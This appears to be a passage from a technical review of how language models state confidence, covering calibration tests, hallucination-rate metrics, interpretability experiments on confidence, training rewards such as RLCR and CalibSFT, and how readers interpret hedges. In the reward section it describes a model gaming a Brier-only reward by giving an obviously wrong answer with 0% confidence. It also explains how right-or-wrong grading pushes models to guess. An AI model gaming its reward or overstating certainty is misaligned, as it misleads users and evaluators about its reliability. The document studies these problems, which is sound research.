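Moore and three co-authors designed a test, LifeEval, in which the right confidence is available for every answer. The test can therefore show whether 80% was the right confidence for a single answer, which an answer key or a resolved event can't do.

The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from US Social Security life tables:

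p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, over all ages i from (guess − radius) to (guess + radius)

Here qᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and Sᵢ is the probability that a person who has reached the given minimum age lives to age i. For example, suppose a woman has reached 100, and the death rates at 100, 101 and 102 are 35%, 38% and 40%. (These rates are made up.) If the model guesses 101 with a radius of one year, the probability that it is right is

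0.35 + 0.65 × 0.38 + 0.65 × 0.62 × 0.40 ≈ 0.76

A model that says 60% is therefore 16 points too low, and one answer is enough to establish this.

This is consistent with Dawid's warning about "true" probabilities of single cases. The 76% is a frequency among women who reach 100, and it is the right answer only because the question gives no other information. If the question described a woman who had just recovered from pneumonia, the reference class and the right answer would both change.

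The 11 models in the test, all from 2024 and 2025, adjusted their confidence too little for the allowed margin of error. When a guess had to be within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When the margin was 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | True probability of its guesses | Stated confidence | ECE |
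|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so all five models guessed almost equally well, but their calibration differed by a factor of ten. The models that reason before answering were the best calibrated. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others.

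LifeEval is a clean test of whether a model can quantify a risk in the world. It doesn't test whether the model can detect gaps in its own knowledge, which is the ability that matters for the bridge. A model could get a perfect score on LifeEval by recalling the life tables, which may have been in its training data, and still state a misprinted date with certainty.

### Choosing whether to answer

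Some widely reported figures about "hallucination" concern a different behaviour. The questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test by a firm that compares AI models, are difficult factual ones, and a model may decline to answer. The test defines

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives late-October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

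The 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Correct answers don't appear in the formula at all, which can produce surprising results. Here are two imaginary models, each with 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never declines | 950 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| Model that mostly declines | 100 | 90 | 810 | 10% | 47% |

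The rate measures how often a model answers when declining would have been better. It doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer counts in full whether the model's stated confidence is 100% or 20%.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would usually have a hallucination rate above zero. The test's main index gives 1 point for a right answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 100. To maximize its expected score, it should answer the first 100 and decline the rest. It would get about 40 wrong, and its hallucination rate would be about 29% (40 wrong answers out of the 140 questions it either got wrong or declined). Declining everything would reduce the rate to zero, but the model would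 lose the net 20 points it gained by answering.

### What fewer errors cost

Even when a model's confidence is calibrated, having it answer only when it is confident can withhold many right answers along with the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They gave each answer a confidence score, choosing the score distributions to match a calibration plot from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Wrong answers tended to score lower than right ones, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. After recalibration, the scores matched the share of right answers almost exactly, with an AUROC of 0.71.

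The distributions are simple enough to check by hand. For a cut-off t on the original scores,

share of right answers above t = 1 − t^1.8

share of wrong answers above t = (1 − t)^1.3

To bring errors down from 25% of all questions to 5%, the model has to withhold four out of five wrong answers. This requires a cut-off of about 0.71, equivalent to a calibrated confidence of about 82%. Only 46% of the right answers lie above it. In the paper's random sample the figure was 48%, so the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. Per 1,000 questions, this means:

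| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Reduce errors to 5% of questions | 360 | 50 | 590 |

Of the 410 remaining answers, 50 (12%) are still wrong, because the 5% is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. By the same formulas, limiting errors to 5% of the answers given would leave only about 20 right answers and one wrong one per 1,000 questions.

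Calibration can't fix this, because the scores are already calibrated. The problem is that right and wrong answers often have the same confidence. Yona and colleagues estimate that the loss is about 28% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The published results they reviewed for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They base their case for faithful uncertainty on this trade-off.

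The simulated confidence scores are more useful to someone who can check answers instead of discarding them. Checking the 590 least confident answers would catch 200 of the 250 errors, compared with about 148 for 590 answers chosen at random. The conjecture study had almost the same AUROC as the simulation but terrible calibration, and its ranking was also useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the scores to decide where to start, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve.

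### Wrong keys and unreliable marking

Every figure based on an answer key assumes that the key is right. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of AA-Omniscience with "ambiguous or erroneous questions revised". (The revision also means that its September and November hallucination rates may not be strictly comparable.)

Errors in an answer key distort measured calibration most at high confidence. Suppose that 5% of the entries are wrong, and that a perfectly calibrated assistant never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The claims it makes with 98% confidence will appear right 93% of the time, and those it makes with 40% confidence will appear right 38% of the time. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the assistant is overconfident when it is nearly certain.

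An answer key can contain the same error as the model. If a guidebook misprints a bridge's opening date as 1931 instead of 1932, and the key's compiler copies it, an assistant that says 1931 with 98% confidence is marked correct, while one that confidently says 1932 looks overconfident. Adding more questions from the same sources wouldn't reveal the problem.

Automatic markers of free-form answers, such as the language model that serves as an "equality checker" in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, can add errors of their own. If a marker rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, then

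measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − m) + (1 − true accuracy) × f

With m and f both at 5%, a true accuracy of 98% is measured as 93%, and a true accuracy of 20% is measured as 23%. The errors pull measured accuracy towards the middle, so a perfectly calibrated assistant looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. LifeEval avoids this problem because it calculates the correct probability. In other tests, people can mark a sample of the answers to estimate m and f, and the evaluator can solve the formula for the true accuracy. This works only if the marker's error rates are the same at every level of confidence, so it would fail with a marker that is more lenient towards confident-sounding replies.

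Researchers also have to decide what to do with replies that don't fit the format. In ConfidenceBench, some models declined to quote from copyrighted books, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have favoured models that refuse difficult questions, but the rule treats caution about copyright as uncertainty about the answer. In the wider study that includes LifeEval, Moore and his co-authors instead excluded unusable replies. These included 54 in which a model had hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", so the test left out some of the replies in which models expressed doubt most naturally. The researchers then kept only the questions that every model had answered usably, which reduced one set of logic questions from 230 to 86.

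### Claims with no settled truth

Some claims are hard to judge true or false because the question is flawed. In the conjecture study, three of the 13 removed problems had no clear true-or-false reading, and two others had a loophole. One of those two allowed a certain quantity to be zero, which made the equation trivial. The model's answer was valid for the question as written but did not solve the problem as intended. Khaitan and colleagues dropped both loophole problems, so neither reading counted.

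Other claims are clear enough, but people disagree about them and no authority can decide who is right. An assistant might say it is 80% sure that a new bridge caused the decline of the town's ferry trade, or that the council was right to build it. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to questions with a clear answer and exclude contested claims. Wang and colleagues drop any forecasting question whose outcome they can't establish. These rules are reasonable for a test, but they limit the results to claims whose truth can be established. A model that is well calibrated on dates and election results may not be well calibrated on causes and judgements, and tests of this kind can't show whether it is.

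One way round this is to replace the claim with a related one that has an answer. "The bridge caused the decline" could become "most historians of the region think that the bridge caused the decline", which a survey could decide. But this changes the target event from truth to expert opinion, and an assistant that is 80% sure of one need not be 80% sure of the other. (Claims that do have a true answer, but one that no human is able to check, raise a separate problem for overseers.)

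## How a stated percentage is produced and trained

All these tests show how often an assistant is right when it says "80%", but not how it produces that number or how training could improve it. Researchers can inspect and alter an open model's computation as it runs, and recent experiments of this kind have begun to trace where the stated percentage comes from.

### From the answer to the number

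Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this restriction to find out when a model forms its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. The prompt ended in a colon, and the model then gave its rating. The activations at the line break can't depend on the later request. If the model formed its confidence only on request, changing those activations in the direction of more or less confidence should not affect the rating.

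In the steering experiment, the researchers subtracted the average activations in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases and added the difference at a single position. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it there lowered the stated confidence. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

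The patching experiment tested whether the line break holds enough information to restore a lost confidence rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other cases, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest category. When they then restored the original activations only at the line break, the stated confidence partly recovered.

The activations at the line break might still represent the answer itself rather than an assessment of it, so the researchers also swapped these activations between questions. Giving a high-confidence question the activations from a low-confidence one lowered its confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

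With a shorter prompt, cutting the connection through which the colon draws on the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings. Cutting the colon's connection to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than cutting its connection to an irrelevant token. The model therefore seems to gather its confidence from the answer, store it just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked for a rating. Most ratings didn't change, though, so this is probably not the only route. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the connection to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the many tokens in between.

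The stored information includes more than a summary of the token probabilities. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while several measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10%. Even so, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer's average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

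### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

A model can have a real internal assessment and still assess the wrong thing. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual share, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

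Each probe picks out a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For these probes, the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer, so the direction that encodes accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the one that encodes stated confidence.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two probes with different directions can also make similar predictions if the activations they use tend to vary together.

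Miao and Ungar's interventions are more convincing. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. They then built a system that estimates accuracy from the activations and steers the stated number to match, and they report that it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The activations evidently contained useful information about the models' accuracy that the stated percentages did not reflect.

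When a model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy partly agreed, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. An overseer may therefore get a better confidence rating by asking for it in a separate prompt, at least with small models like these.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

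A model's internal confidence affects whether it answers, as well as the number it states. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it answered 63.7% correctly. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and a warning that some might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly where its rescaled token probability had been low the first time. Its stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after the researchers controlled for token probability.

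To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The size of this effect is partly due to how the researchers constructed the steering direction, which they based on the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The direction may therefore encode a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

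GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, but this raised the accuracy of its remaining answers by only about five points, to 69.1%. Its rescaled token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so its decisions to abstain must have followed its confidence quite loosely.

### A reward for honest numbers

If the information is already in the model, training may be able to connect it to the stated number. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to predict its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target, according to Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Damani and colleagues themselves use reward training instead. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, discuss what could be wrong with the answer, and state a confidence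 c. The reward is

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model gets a point for a right answer and pays the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × (−c²) = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

Only the last term contains the stated confidence, c, and that term is smallest when c = p. An honest report then scores p², which rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always scores higher.

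The next table applies this to a model that assigns a 60% chance to the bridge having opened in 1931 and a 40% chance to 1932. The table compares the RLCR reward with a reward for right answers alone and with the Brier penalty alone.

| Reply | Right answers only | Brier penalty only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931, 60% sure | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1931, 100% sure | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1932, 40% sure | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
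| 1066, 0% sure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model rewarded only for right answers gets the same reward for an answer whether it states an honest 60% or falsely claims certainty. Using the Brier penalty alone is even worse, because the model can minimize the penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer, such as an absurd year when asked for a date, with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that a model trained only for calibration may learn to do this.

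Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier penalty in the sum. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest "1931, 60% sure" would get 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the absurd year would still score higher. The weights also matter, because if the Brier penalty counted double, an honest reply with probability p of being right would get 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%.

The proof shows which reply is best but doesn't show that training will find it. Damani and colleagues tested whether it does with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. During training, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to give the model good reason to be unsure about them. The table also gives averages over six other sets of questions, which the models had not trained on.

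| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correct answers apparently claimed near-certainty almost every time. Its ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate, 37%, and its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE was lower than the base model's only because it got more answers right.

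RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. On the other datasets, the error was still 0.21, which is far too large to rely on the model's stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to these unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 100%.

The written discussion of possible errors improved calibration less than the reward did. Removing the discussion raised RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding one to the model trained only for right answers lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

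### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Rewarding a model only for right answers grades it the way most published benchmarks do. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains a made-up claim.

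"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that adding more tests for hallucination won't be enough. A model that admits uncertainty would do well on those tests but score lower on all the others than an otherwise identical model that guesses. This conclusion rests on an argument about incentives rather than an experiment, although the RLCR comparison shows how a right-or-wrong reward can affect stated confidence.

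Their remedy is to tell the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and only an answer with more than a 90% chance of being right is worth giving. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives the penalty as 2, but the formula makes it 3.)

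Kalai and colleagues call the ability to follow such thresholds behavioural calibration. The model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, but it never has to state a percentage. Stating the threshold also makes the test fairer, because the same policy is then best at every value of t. When a benchmark penalizes errors by an undisclosed amount, a model that answers often and one that answers rarely may each be following the best policy for a different penalty.

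### The numbers a model never tries

Reward training can be slow even with a good reward, because a model learns only from the replies it produces. If it never outputs "30%", it can't learn that "30%" would have earned a higher reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

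They show how this slows learning in a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of numbers. The push that training gives to each number is

probability of stating the number × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model outputs "90%" in 98% of its replies and "30%" in the other 2%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.57 for "90%" and 0.21 for "30%", so "30%" is better, but training's push towards it is only about 0.007. If the model output each number half the time, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong. A batch of eight replies, the usual size in these experiments, has an 85% chance of containing no "30%" at all.

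The problem persisted after training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and compared its results on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath. Accuracy fell from about 91% on MATH-500 to about 52% on MinervaMath, a drop of 39.1 percentage points, but average stated confidence fell by only 9.7 points. The model had learned to lower its confidence in general, but not how much harder some questions were.

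Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of imitation training that comes before the reward training. The original model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a new confidence for the model to imitate:

target = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × z

Here q is the share of the 50 attempts that were right, and z is again 1 if the attempt itself was right and 0 if it was wrong. For a question that the model solves 30% of the time, the target is 0.65 for a right attempt and 0.15 for a wrong one. The average target over all attempts is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30, the same as the success rate. If the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, its best answer is 30%.

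About 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions either every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore drew equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model would train on the whole scale. They trained it to imitate the reasoning from correct attempts only, but the stated confidence from all attempts, so that it could learn to express doubt about its errors without learning to make them.

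The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

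CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC when Wang and colleagues combined it with four other reward methods. By itself, however, it raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31 on GSM8K's easy, school-level problems. The model got 95% of these problems right, so nearly all of the error must have been underconfidence. A likely reason is that low targets were as common as high ones in the balanced training set. Training with RLCR afterwards brought ECE back down to 0.03.

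### The success rate and the single answer

The CalibSFT target mixes the model's success rate on a question with whether this particular answer is right. These two standards are easy to confuse because both concern truth. In RLCR, the model states its confidence after answering, and the reward depends on that one answer. But *Position* cites RLCR as a way to train a model to predict its success rate on a question before it answers.

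The two standards can require different numbers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. In 40% of its attempts it finds a way to check its result, and 60% of those attempts are right. In the rest it finds no way to check, and 10% are right.

| Attempt | Share of attempts | Share right | Confidence by success rate | Confidence by single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a check | 40% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
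| Without a check | 60% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

An assistant that always says 30% and one that says 60% or 10%, depending on the check, are both calibrated to the truth over all attempts. But a tester who measures the overall success rate would consider 60% twice as high as it should be, while a user who has seen the check succeed would consider 30% much too low. RLCR favours the more specific numbers because their average reward is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.15, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 for always saying 30%.

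CalibSFT falls between the two. If an attempt clearly proves its answer, confidence in that answer should be 100%, but the target is only 65%. Wang and colleagues accept this bias towards the success rate because it makes the targets less noisy. The later reward training, which scores single answers, can correct it.

The better standard depends on when someone needs the number. The success rate is useful before there is an answer, for example to decide whether to send the question to a stronger model. Once someone has an answer, they need the confidence in that answer to decide whether to check it. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o's confidence in a single attempt was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than its success rate over 20 runs.

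The success rate also differs from answer agreement. If a model gives the misprinted 1931 in 98 of 100 replies, its agreement is 98%, but its success rate is at most 2%.

### An attempt to train on agreement

This difference helps explain an experiment that failed and then seemed to succeed. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state in one reply the confidence that would otherwise take ten sampled answers to estimate. Cacioli preregistered the method and the criteria for success. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should state for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

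The registered plan used only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right. On those questions, the number of right answers equals the number that match the most common answer, so the targets in effect measured agreement.

The training failed. On new questions, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli attributes the failure to the lack of low-confidence examples. All ten answers were right on 963 of the 1,107 questions, so the model could do well in training by always outputting 95%.

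Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the model's stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so its confidence separated good answers from bad ones without being calibrated. Accuracy again fell to about 50%. Since it had fallen just as far with the filter, imitating wrong answers was probably not the main cause of the drop.

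Removing the filter supplied the missing low-confidence examples, but it also changed what the model's stated confidence was trained to match. A question on which the model gave the same wrong answer ten times now had a target of 5%, despite perfect agreement. The successful version therefore trained the model on its success rate, which requires an answer key. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal, but it is that high because the signal counts right answers and so already uses the key.

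The experiment leaves open whether a model can learn to state how often its own answers agree. A fair test would need many questions on which the model's answers vary, and targets that don't depend on whether the answers are right.

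## What the listener understands

In the bridge example, the assistant said it was 80% sure and its readers came away 95% sure on average. Better training can bring the 80% closer to the truth. But a user who has to decide whether to rely on the date acts on her own belief, whatever number the assistant wrote. One more standard therefore applies calibration to that belief:

P(claim is true | reader's belief after the reply = p) = p

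The target event is still the truth of the claim. The score is now the probability the reader assigns to the claim, and the reference class is a set of pairs, each made up of a reply and a reader.

Suppose a town council wants to put the bridge's opening year on a plaque. Replacing a wrong plaque costs £1,000, and checking the year at the archive costs £150. The assistant is 80% confident in the year it gives, and claims like this one are true 80% of the time. Ordering the plaque unchecked therefore costs £200 on average, so the archive visit is worth making. But a clerk who is 95% sure after reading the assistant's answer expects to lose only £50 on average, and wrongly orders the plaque without checking.

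### Words without agreed odds

The problem is worse when the assistant states its confidence in words. The classic account is *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) by Sherman Kent, who worked on US intelligence estimates. Kent recalls an estimate of March 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65:35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman's staff had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

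Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart of words and odds. Their first draft had 11 levels, but they dropped it because the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and readers wouldn't have noticed them. The second had five levels between certainty and impossibility. The table compares some of its terms, including synonyms that Kent accepted, with median judgements that Fagen-Ulmschneider collected in 2015. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists those medians.

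| Expression | Kent's chart | Median judgement in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% ± 6 | 95% ± 10.9 |
| Probable | 75% ± 12 | 70% ± 14.7 |
| Likely | 75% ± 12 | 70% ± 11.3 |
| Probably not | 30% ± 10 | 25% ± 14.4 |
| Unlikely | 30% ± 10 | 20% ± 15.0 |
| Improbable | 30% ± 10 | 10% ± 17.5 |

The two columns roughly agree on the positive words but differ more on the negative ones. Kent anticipated this in a footnote, warning that an analyst who writes "improbable" for a 30% chance will probably sound much more negative than she intends. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, likewise found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions.

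Language models have picked up most of this vocabulary. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models ten times what probability each of 11 expressions stands for, and compared the averages with a synthesis of 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave higher probabilities for all except the fixed points ("impossible", "even chance" and "certain"). The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Hardly anyone takes "possible" to mean 37%, because one group of people reads it as close to zero and another as close to 50%.

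A listener's confidence also depends on whether the speaker calls an answer likely or calls the alternatives unlikely. In the human studies, the average values of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. By those averages, a reader told that the year is unlikely to be anything other than 1931 should be 15 points surer of 1931 than a reader told that 1931 is likely. For the models, the difference is only about four points.

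Petridis and colleagues infer that people will underestimate the probability a model means to convey with a hedge. This follows only if a model means the same probability when it writes a hedge as it understands when it reads one, which they partly tested. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model what number that word stood for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B, which is worse than the average error of about 25 from always answering 50.

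This test used words on their own, and hedges in real answers are less orderly. Liu and Cohan found that a model's hedges don't keep a stable meaning from one task to another, partly because their meaning shifts with the model's accuracy. In ten of their 13 models, the confidence behind a given hedge rose with accuracy on the task, with correlations of 0.47 or more. "Probably" therefore tends to go with more confidence on an easy set of questions than on a hard one, and a reader who sees only the word can't correct for this.

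### What people believe after reading an answer

People are usually too confident in a model's answers, because ordinary answers contain so few hedges. Hedged answers should leave them too doubtful if they take hedges to mean lower probabilities than models do. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this overconfidence with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and from GPT-4o mini for trivia. The researchers took the models' own confidence from token probabilities (P(True) for the trivia), which participants never saw.

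In the first experiment, the models explained their answers. In the second, the researchers had them write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence, and varied the length of the explanation. This let the researchers simulate an honest assistant afterwards by keeping only the ratings in which the wording fit the model's confidence, for example "not sure" where GPT-3.5's confidence was 65% or less and "sure" where it was above 75%.

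| | Model's own confidence: ECE / AUROC | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but ordinary explanations didn't convey this information, and readers could barely tell the two apart. The calibration gap varied more across models. It was large for the two older models and small for GPT-4o mini, whose own confidence was somewhat too low.

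Part of the readers' overconfidence may also come from how the researchers chose the questions. To cover all levels of model confidence, they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who knew its usual accuracy and gave that figure every time would have looked 22 points overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got 50% right in the experiment and 51% on the full set.

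Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". AUROC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the single sentences, which is no real difference. Readers could therefore still be too sure of an answer if a long, fluent explanation follows a calibrated percentage.

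Matched wording improved both measures for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, which inflates the improvement, but for GPT-3.5 the average results over all the cut-offs they tried (ECE 0.203, AUROC 0.649) were still better than those for the ordinary explanations. A more serious limit is that no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Over time, people might come to trust such wording more, or stop noticing it.

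Matched wording didn't make participants' own answers more accurate either. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they had rejected. They could now see which answers were doubtful, but they had no better ones to replace them with. The council clerk is better off because she can check doubtful answers in the archive.

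### Training on a reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, turn the listener's belief into a training target. In their set-up, a user asks for a text z, such as a paragraph about a bridge, and later faces a question x whose answer is y. Having read the text, the reader gives a probability to each possible answer, written f(x, z). The model is "linguistically calibrated" with respect to that reader if those forecasts are calibrated. One version of the condition is

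P(reader's top answer is right | reader's probability for it = β) = β, for every β

Under this definition, any wording is calibrated if it leaves the reader with the right odds, whether it is "60%", "I'm fairly sure" or "either 1931 or 1932". The definition also applies to long texts, which have no single confidence, because only the question the reader later faces needs to have an answer.

Band and colleagues justify the definition by its effect on decisions. If a person's forecasts are fully calibrated, she can work out the average loss of any policy that depends on them, such as "order the plaque if I'm at least 85% sure", as accurately as if she knew the true probabilities. She can then choose the best such policy. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, as with the forecaster who always says 60%.

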